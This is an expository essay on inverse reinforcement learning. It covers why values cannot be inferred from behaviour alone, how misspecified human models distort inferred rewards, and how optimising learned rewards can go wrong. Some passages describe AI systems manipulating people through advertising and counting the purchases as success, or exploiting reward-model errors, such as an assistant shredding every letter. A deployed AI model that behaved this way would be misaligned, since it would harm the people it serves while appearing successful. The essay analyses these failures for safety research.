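1. Given any compatible pair, a short instruction (apply p to R) produces the policy, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the instruction.
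2. Given the policy, a short instruction produces each degenerate pair, so K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is to ignore the input, return π and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy one, it is to search through the actions for the highest reward and to reward an action if it is the one π would take.
3. Putting these together, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every compatible pair.

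The numbers a and b don't depend on the person. If the shortest program for someone's complete policy were a billion bits long and the two instructions totaled 500 bits, every degenerate pair would be at most 500 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. A reasonable pair and its sign-reversed version are even closer in length, because a program for one needs only two extra minus signs to produce the other.

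These results depend on the programming language. In a language that represented the reasonable pair by the single symbol 0 and gave every other pair an enormously long code, the reasonable pair would be the simplest. Translating from one language to another adds only a constant to the length of any program, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their propositions to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out the operations above. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old, unsolved problem.

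The size of the constants matters too. In the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and 500 bits changes them by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. A proof that the degenerate pairs are within 500 bits of the shortest pair therefore doesn't establish that a simplicity prior would favour them. The reasonable pair could be 500 bits shorter and far more probable, or a billion bits longer and far less probable. In a report published in 2018 by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, a reviewer made a related complaint that the submitted draft showed only that the degenerate pairs belonged to a group of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with an unspecified constant. The reviewer wanted an upper limit on that constant.

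The sign-reversed twin is probably a few bits simpler or more complex than the original. A language with a built-in command for finding the largest number and none for the smallest would favour planners that pursue their rewards, but that feature of the language is weak evidence that Ruth wants to stop smoking.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting computing time as well does not solve it, because the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower, since finding the reward for each possible action means running the policy again, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner that can read its reward function's program could detect the greedy case and run the policy only once. Counting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, and counting only the planner's favours the greedy pair. Requiring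 the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them at the shop and another at home.

Rohin Shah, who edited the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, is more cautious. In a note on Armstrong's earlier, informal version of the theorem, he points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to all the ways machine learning favours simple models, though he considers it suggestive for them.

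### Is the reasonable explanation longer?

The proofs leave open the possibility that the explanation most people would accept is also the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't. They offer qualitative arguments instead of a proof, because defining "reasonable" formally would come close to solving the problem.

One argument is that a reasonable planner has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The planner has to capture the size of this effect, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and not just the general fact that irrelevant numbers influence people. A reasonable pair specifies how far a person falls short of their own goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because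 in them the person either never makes a mistake or makes an equally bad one at every step.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In other experiments, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values. So choosing one reasonable pair would require information about whose judgement to use, which the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

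These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but a person's whole policy is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest program for the policy. The brain may contain something like a set of wants and a flawed planner. If so, the shortest program for the policy might describe those two parts and run them. Each degenerate pair is built from the policy, so it would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it.

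The best reply is that a program for the reasonable pair has to provide both the policy and the person's degree of error in every situation. If no short program can derive the errors from the policy, the pair must be substantially longer than the policy, and so longer than the degenerate pairs. The draft submitted to NeurIPS included this as an assumption in a theorem. The same reviewer at first called the assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the explanation. The later version explicitly presents the claim that reasonable pairs are longer as a conjecture. It seems plausible, but nobody has shown that a short derivation is impossible.

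Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where one could invent equally degenerate theories but Occam's razor seems to work well. Armstrong answers this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angels, but either theory will do for making predictions. Two explanations of Ruth's behaviour are just as hard to tell apart, but a system that maximises one reward will keep cigarettes away from her, while a system that maximises the other will buy them.

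### Why more accurate predictions don't help

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without using any measure of simplicity. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because real learners have neither advantage, and he considers even this wide open.

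His explanation starts from the fact that machine learning normally progresses by making more accurate predictions. A perfectly accurate model of Ruth would reproduce her smoking whenever there was a packet on the table. To do better than she does, a system has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and greater accuracy doesn't help with that. The model of human error, which IRL researchers often represent by a little random noise, is therefore "the main affair". Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't solve the problem either, because the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone is looking for.

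Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Designing a city or running a company is not such a domain. This judgement is informal, but it is a reason not to expect methods that work on simple tasks to work for decisions with wide consequences.

### Assumptions that would settle the matter

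People often judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. The agreement is evidence that such assumptions exist, but it doesn't show what they are or whether they are good.

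Armstrong develops the idea in *Normative assumptions: regret*, which defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between two pairs with the same policy. In Bayesian terms, this means changing the pairs' prior probabilities. No observation could confirm such an assumption, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way to discover a reward that exists independently.

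His main example assumes that people reveal what they want when they express regret (the feeling, not the loss of reward). Someone is randomly given either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Under this assumption, the learner can infer that the person prefers the sword, but not that the person is rational. An anti-rational person might want the sword and want to lie about it, but fail at lying and tell the truth. To rule this out, the learner would need to see whether the person's other actions consistently pursue what they say they want. If they do, a preference for simplicity helps, because "rational about everything" is a shorter description than a list of separate ways of being rational and anti-rational.

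The assumption also needs exceptions. People who have just received a present from a formal relative may hide their disappointment, and a reader commented on the essay that someone might regret every choice they make. Armstrong suggests asking people when an expression of regret is likely to be genuine, but the learner then has to assume that their answers are correct. Without a good account of the exceptions, the learner again has difficulty telling complicated errors from values.

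Another proposal would require people to be reasonably good at getting what they want. This would exclude Ruth's sign-reversed twin, the anti-greedy pair and probably the indifferent one. A reader commenting on Armstrong's summary of his reward-learning results suggests a prior that scores a planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions. But the fully rational planner scores highest, so this prior alone would favour the conclusion that Ruth smokes because she wants to, and that every other bad habit is a preference too.

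Readers of Armstrong's informal version proposed checking candidate reward functions against obvious cases. For example, someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves. Armstrong agrees that each such test excludes many reward functions, but replies that a vast number of wrong ones remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough tests to exclude them all amounts to writing the reward function by hand. The proponent of the tests thought a modest set might generalise well enough. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns a learner with no normative assumptions and doesn't show how many assumptions would be enough.

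*"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that the right assumption could be far simpler than human values themselves. Armstrong describes a short rule that searches an agent's program for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the rule finds both, it returns the first component as the reward function, even if that component is millions of lines long. A human brain has no such tidy layout, so the rule would find nothing there and return a reward of zero.

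### Whether other kinds of evidence escape the result

Ruth could tell the system that she wants to stop smoking. But speaking is an action, so her statement is part of her policy, and all five explanations can account for it. The indifferent planner says the words from habit, and the greedy pair has a reward for saying them. To treat the statement as a report of her values, the system has to assume that people usually know what they want and are honest about it. That assumption is normative, though it is reasonable for many purposes, and a system trained on human writing may already have learned something like it.

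Looking inside the head can provide evidence that behaviour does not, because two people with the same policy can have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. She might want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, but the program she follows might fit only one. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Looking inside would distinguish them, provided that the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represent those things. A brain has no such labels, so the observer needs a theory of which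 processes count as wants.

Even when we fully understand an agent's program, what the agent wants can remain unclear. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again, and continues alternating this way. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants. No further fact about the agent would decide between these descriptions.

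The same ambiguity arises when a system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. That conclusion follows if the planner is rational in all circumstances. But if the planner stops working properly under manipulation, people may buy the product without wanting it at all. A system that assumes a fully rational planner could therefore manipulate people into buying things and count the purchases as evidence that it is doing well.

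Armstrong's later research agenda uses the content of people's thoughts. It begins with what he calls partial preferences, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes as simple comparisons between two things, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The agenda sorts these comparisons by level, so that preferences about one's own preferences can guide how the others are combined, and gradually builds a single utility function. Mental models give the learner more information than it has in the theorem's setting, where it has only the policy. But someone still has to decide which thoughts count as preferences and how to resolve conflicts between them.

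Another approach is to learn from people whose rewards are already known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without an explicit theory of mistakes. They prove that, under standard assumptions, this approaches the best possible inference as the data grow, as long as the behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as in training. The earlier theorem doesn't apply, because the correct rewards are extra information that no amount of unlabelled behaviour would contain. An experimenter can supply them for a laboratory task by assigning the goal, but for Ruth's smoking, someone would first have to decide what she wants.

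An observer can also learn part of what a person values from weaker assumptions about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret falls to zero over time, it can identify the preferred action in each state but can draw no general conclusion about how the person ranks the others. If it instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can put a limit on the error in the inferred reward that depends on how often the person visited each state. The paper notes, however, that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action exactly, which people with limited abilities cannot do.

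## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong

A learner cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so it has to assume a model of how people behave, and any simple model is only roughly right. Depending on how the model is wrong, the harm ranges from none to inferring the opposite of the person's preferences.

### Surer and still wrong

Suppose someone endorses eating salad. When they order lunch a day ahead, they choose salad over a doughnut 80% of the time, but at the counter, with the doughnuts on display, they choose the doughnut 70% of the time. A learner observes only the choices at the counter and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Under this model, the log odds of choosing one option over the other equal the difference in their rewards, so the learner infers that the reward for a doughnut is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than for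 a salad.

The standard error of this estimate after n choices is about 1/√(n × 0.7 × 0.3), which is 0.69 for 10 choices and 0.07 for 1,000. After ten choices, seven of them doughnuts, a learner with a uniform prior over the probability of taking a doughnut still assigns a one-in-nine chance that the person prefers salad. After 1,000 choices in the same proportion, that chance is practically zero. But if the advance orders reflect the person's values, the true difference is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The estimate is then off by 2.2, and more data shrinks its standard error without bringing it closer to the true value.

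This follows from a general result in statistics about the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts data that really come from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the average log-likelihood that a learner loses per observation by using Q instead of P. If the choices are independent, each one shifts the log odds between two candidate rewards, on average, by the difference between their divergences. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, as long as the prior doesn't exclude it. When the behavioural model is right, this candidate is the true reward or one that predicts the same behaviour. When the model is wrong, it is the reward that best predicts the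 actions, which may not be close to the person's values.

At the counter, a difference of 0.85 predicts the choices perfectly, so checking the learner's predictions there would reveal no fault. The true difference has a divergence of 0.58, so each choice typically multiplies the odds against it by about 1.8.

The best-fitting candidate also depends on where the data come from. If half the observations were advance orders and the learner ignored the distinction, it would see doughnuts 45% of the time and infer a slight preference for salad. If only a tenth were advance orders, it would see doughnuts 65% of the time and infer a preference for doughnuts, even though the person's values were the same. A better model could fit both kinds of choice by including a temptation of about 2.2 in favour of any doughnut on display. But it would be a normative assumption that the display, rather than planning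 ahead, distorts the person's choices.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans trace the problem to training that rewards learners only for predicting actions. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal can do worse if one detail is slightly wrong. Suppose the mistaken model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the person's action on each boring day and 0.01 to their action on the last day, while the model with the right goal understates the person's persistence and assigns 0.9 to their action on every day. The full record is then about 140 times as likely under the mistaken model.

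Steinhardt and Evans argue that more detailed data won't reliably favour the right model. They consider it reasonable to expect that it would, since someone pursuing a goal does a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. But linguists expected models of language built on sentence structure to predict text better than models based only on which words follow which, and for a long time the cruder models did better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, and concentrating on getting those right.

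They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The learner has to infer how much she values completing it. A fully rational person would do the work immediately or not at all. After six days, a learner that assumed rationality with random noise was very confident that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort, so an assistant using this model might have cancelled it. When she did the work, this learner attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. Another learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give disproportionate weight to whatever is immediate and so keep putting off unpleasant work. It never became confident that the task wasn't worth the effort to her.

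### When a nearly right model is good enough

In these examples the model misses something large. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small mismatch could do as much damage. Their learner has no prior and picks the reward parameters that make the data most probable. They measure the mismatch as the KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

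Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They take any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the mismatch, however small, and construct a person who stays within the limit in every state but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. Every recorded action is also the person's most likely action. The paper states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. In general, the construction guarantees only about a quarter of that squared distance, because the inferred reward may lie midway between the extremes, but the error is still very large.

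In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better if the reward parameter is near 0, and high numbers are better if it is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational with one exception: when the parameter is below 0.001, they overweight a tiny window around one number by a factor of a billion. If that number is 1, a learner that sees the person choose it infers a parameter near 1 when the true parameter is near 0.

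The mismatch is small only if the window is extremely narrow. A window 10⁻¹² wide contains less than a thousandth of the total probability, so the person would hardly ever choose a number in it, even though no number outside it is more likely. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

Their positive result gives a limit on the error:

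E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)]

Here θ* is the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. The person's policy is π*, and π̂ is the policy the assumed model predicts for someone with the true reward. The average on the left is over possible datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least c.

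With plentiful data, a small mismatch means that the true parameters fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones. Under strong log-concavity, parameters far from the best fit do much worse, so the true ones must be nearby. For the person at the lunch counter, the mismatch is 0.58 and c is about 0.16 over the relevant range, which limits the squared error to 7.3. The actual squared error is 5.0. The theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case because the model is far from correct. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the mismatch to a quarter.

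Strong log-concavity can fail, even though it seems natural that making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person move up then supports both low and high values of the parameter.

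The paper also bounds the mismatch itself for two common biases, short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about what actions lead to. In both cases, the mismatch is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the factor can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 for the learner and 0.97 for the person, the bound on the divergence is 500, which is too loose to be useful.

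The experiments produced much smaller errors than these limits allow. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past squares of lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable waypoint. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from a person who either underestimated this chance or gave too little weight to future rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, it had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to fly. In every case, a small mismatch between modelled and actual behaviour came with a small error in the inferred reward.

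Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal flying inferred the wrong position for the pad, and its error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into its model. Similarly, Skalse and Abate report that reducing the mismatch also reduced the error in simulations by Chan and colleagues. But Hong and colleagues improved the model by blending in the policy it was supposed to describe. Scientists who correct one bias at a time don't have that policy to blend in, and fixing one of two biases that partly cancel could increase the error.

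### When a small mismatch is enough to mislead

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which mismatches each standard model tolerates when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best policies, whatever the exact pattern of the person's mistakes, if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The person at the lunch counter doesn't meet this condition, because they usually take the option they value less.

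The model can still get the whole ranking of policies right if it is wrong about β, the reliability of the person's choices, but not if it is wrong about anything else. The maximum-entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on unpredictability, and the optimality model tolerates no mismatch with how the person actually behaves.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. In 2023 Skalse and Abate supposed that if the assumed discount factor and beliefs were close to the true ones, the inferred reward would be close to the true reward. This holds for a single delayed reward. If a person with a daily discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent between 10 units now and some reward in 20 days, that reward must be worth 82 units to them before discounting. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 infers 66, and one that assumes 0.95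 infers 28. The error is serious in the last case, but it grows gradually with the mismatch.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this supposition fails when there is no restriction on the possible rewards. The paper uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. It proves that if the learner's discount factor differs from the person's by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers will be within a distance of 0.5 of the person's. The same holds if the learner is wrong about the effects of a single action in a single state. The proofs rely on large rewards that cancel under one discount factor but not under another, as in the earlier example of the bakery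 on the way to work. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right value.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a small change to the observed policy can make the learner infer a nearly opposite ranking of policies. The change can come from a bias or from limited data. For example, if one option is worth 0.02 more than another, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it 50.5% of the time. If a bias lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers the reverse preference.

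Such errors can matter, because someone who chooses almost at random may still care a great deal and simply choose unreliably. Considering only reward functions of a certain overall size does not help, since potential shaping can increase a reward function's size without affecting behaviour.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate consider IRL highly sensitive to errors in the model of human behaviour. Both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the person's behaviour, and treat cases where several rewards fit equally well as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases.

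The limit on the error depends heavily on the constant c. The likelihood is flat in the direction of any potential shaping, so c is zero and the limit is infinite. Even with c at 0.001, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a squared error of 20. In all the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner had to find a single number, so there were no such flat directions. A reward function with a separate value for every transition has at least one for each state.

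The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters. This distance can be large even when two reward functions rank every policy the same way, and it can be tiny when they rank policies in opposite orders, if the parameters of both are small. Hong and colleagues also average the error over datasets for one true reward, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function under consideration.

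The optimistic result is therefore most relevant when designers know the form of the reward and are missing only a few numbers, such as the position of a landing pad, which is not the case for human values in general. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the learner's candidate rewards to exclude the pairs behind the negative theorems, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Neither paper establishes how large the errors would typically be for a complicated reward learned from real people.

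### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

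If the cheaper pack is worth 2 units more to the shopper, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the purchase of the more expensive pack a probability of 0.12. Under the reverse preference, the probability is 0.88. Each such purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion by more than seven. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only one pack, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because the purchase would have a probability of 1 under every reward function.

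Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to them, and the robot interpreted it using a different list of routes. The researchers then compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved using the right list. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested, but the averages differed:

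| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who has the best route | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Both | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person lacks | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Both | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person lacks | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The largest loss in the last row, 24.7, came when the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. In the peanut case, the robot also infers the opposite of what the shopper wants, because the only pack the shopper noticed was the worse of the two on the robot's list.

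Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two averages cancel. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected loss is zero when both orders are equally likely. They suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a longer list also increases the risk of including good options the person never had, as with the peanuts.

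The lists in these tests were random, but another test used a plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. Wrongly including this one route led to a loss of 0.67. The opposite problem, in which the person chooses something missing from the robot's list, is easy for the robot to detect. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default.

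### Many people treated as one

Reward models usually learn from comparisons made by many people, but the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single reward function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

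The reason is easiest to see when the data contain every pair equally often. At the best fit, the model's predictions for each option A match the data in total:

Σ P̂(A over B) = Σ P(A over B)

Both sums run over all other options B. The left side sums the model's predictions, and the right side sums the proportions of people who chose A over each B, which gives A's average Borda count. In the model, options with higher rewards have higher predicted totals, so the rewards must rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

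Suppose 60% of a canteen's customers rank curry first, soup second and toast third. The other 40% can't eat spicy food and rank soup first, toast second and curry last. If a dish gets two points for each first place and one for each second, curry averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, soup averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and toast averages 0.4. The learned reward puts soup first, and the fitted model predicts that 42% of people would choose curry over soup, when 60% would. Soup may well be the better choice for the group. But if the designers had left toast out of the comparisons, curry would have come first, although nobody's opinion of curry or soup would have changed.

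*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves that a group determines the entire ranking once its share of the data exceeds (T − 1)/(N + T). T is the number of options, and N is the smallest number of options that the group ranks between any two on which people disagree. In the canteen, T is 3 and N is 0, so the threshold is two thirds. The threshold applies to the share of the data, not of the people, so someone who answers ten times as many questions has ten times the influence.

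Pooling does preserve what everyone agrees on. Lin and Brown consider people with different goals who all strongly object to unsafe actions. If the penalty for an unsafe action is large enough to outweigh any difference in other rewards, everyone prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the learned reward also gives every safe course of action a higher value than every unsafe one. For tasks of 50 steps with other rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, a penalty above 100 is enough.

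They tested this in two simulated tasks in which people agreed on safety but disagreed about how fast or in which direction to move. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The learned reward favoured safe over unsafe behaviour, but it also overrated the majority's preferred way of moving. A designer who adds such a reward to a new task to make a robot safer will also push the robot towards the majority's preferred speed or direction, even if the task calls for a different one.

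## Proofs about acting on a learned reward: when is it accurate enough to be safe?

Even with a correct behavioural model, a reward function learned from finite data has some error. Developers often measure its average error on new data of the same kind as the training data. This average can be tiny even when the policy that maximises the learned reward is terrible, because the learned reward may be highest where data are scarce and the estimate is wrong.

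In an invented example, a household assistant can answer, file or shred a letter. It has learned the reward for each action from 1,000 letters.

| Action | Letters in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 399 | 1 | 1 |
| File | 600 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shred | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is wrong on only one letter in a thousand, by 1.1, so its average error is 0.0011, about a tenth of a percent of the range of true rewards. A test on 500 new letters from the same source would have about a 61% chance of containing no shredding, in which case the measured error would be zero. But an assistant that maximises the learned reward shreds every letter, which is the worst possible policy.

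Such mistakes are more common than a single bad example suggests, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. If 100 options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. Options with less data have larger standard errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a bad option with very few samples can therefore get the highest estimate by chance, even if the learner has plenty of data on a good one.

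### How small the error must be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. They measure the error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a chosen ε and L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

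Their first result is reassuring. If the data include every action in every state, there is always some ε small enough to make the distribution safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper on LessWrong gives a sufficient condition:

ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) × (range of J / range of R) × min D(s, a) × L

J is a policy's expected total discounted reward, and D(s, a) is the share of the data in which action a occurs in state s. The assistant makes only one decision per letter, so the first two factors come to 1/√2, and an error below about 0.0007 guarantees that the assistant won't adopt the worst policy. Calculating the threshold directly gives 0.001, because shredding can't come out best unless the learned reward for it is wrong by at least 1.

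The permitted error shrinks with the rarest state-action combination's share of the data. With a million combinations, even perfectly balanced data give each a share of one in a million. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the formula then requires an average error below about 7 parts in 100 million. A developer could hardly train a model to that accuracy, let alone confirm it with a test.

In practice, developers have to accept some average error in the learned reward, up to a fixed limit. Fluri and colleagues prove that, whatever the limit, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy stays within situations that together make up a smaller share of the data than that limit. This is because a reward model could give the maximum reward to everything the bad policy does and be right everywhere else. Its average error would be below the limit, but the bad policy would be optimal for it.

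Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to such requests, but a harmful answer can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data contain almost no answers in that style, so the reward model could rate them highly with hardly any effect on its average error. Adding examples of that style would not be enough if there were many others. With a permitted error of 1% and 100 harmful policies that each use a different style, at least one policy's answers must make up 1% or less of the data, so every possible data distribution is unsafe.

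### Penalties for leaving familiar ground

Developers of language models usually try to prevent this with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model to maximise the learned reward minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this training. The best policy under this objective is

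π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R̂(a) / λ)

Here π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability of action a, and R̂(a) is the learned reward. If the reference policy handles letters in the same proportions as the data, and λ = 0.1, the assistant will shred only about 0.6% of letters instead of all of them. But if the learned reward for shredding were 2 instead of 1.1, the assistant would shred about 98%, although the average error would still be only 0.002.

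The problem is worse for rarer actions. If the reference policy shredded one letter in a million, a learned reward of about 2.5 for shredding would be enough to make the assistant shred 90% of letters, yet it would add only 0.0000025 to the average error. This is because the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while the action's weight in the average error is inversely proportional to its rarity.

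Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, comparisons of the reference policy's responses are an unsafe source of data, even with the penalty. Fluri expects this condition to hold for real language models, which give almost all possible responses a very small probability. But if the error is low enough, the penalised policy is guaranteed to do better than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the true reward with the penalty.

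These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. A real network's prior assumptions might help it infer from other examples that people don't want their letters destroyed. Fluri says that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and that it isn't yet known how many practical failures have this cause. Experiments do show true reward rising and then falling as optimisation continues. Fluri considers the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems about right. The results show that low test error doesn't prove safety, but they don't give a probability of failure.

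### Ranking actions by their lower bounds

Another remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate and choosing the action with the highest result. If the penalty in the letter example is 1/√n for an action with n examples, answering scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, filing scores 0.76 and shredding scores 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the assistant now answers the letters. This penalty grows much faster than the RLHF penalty as actions become rarer. When an action goes from one in a thousand to one in a million, 1/√n becomes about 32 times larger, while the logarithm in the RLHF penalty only doubles.

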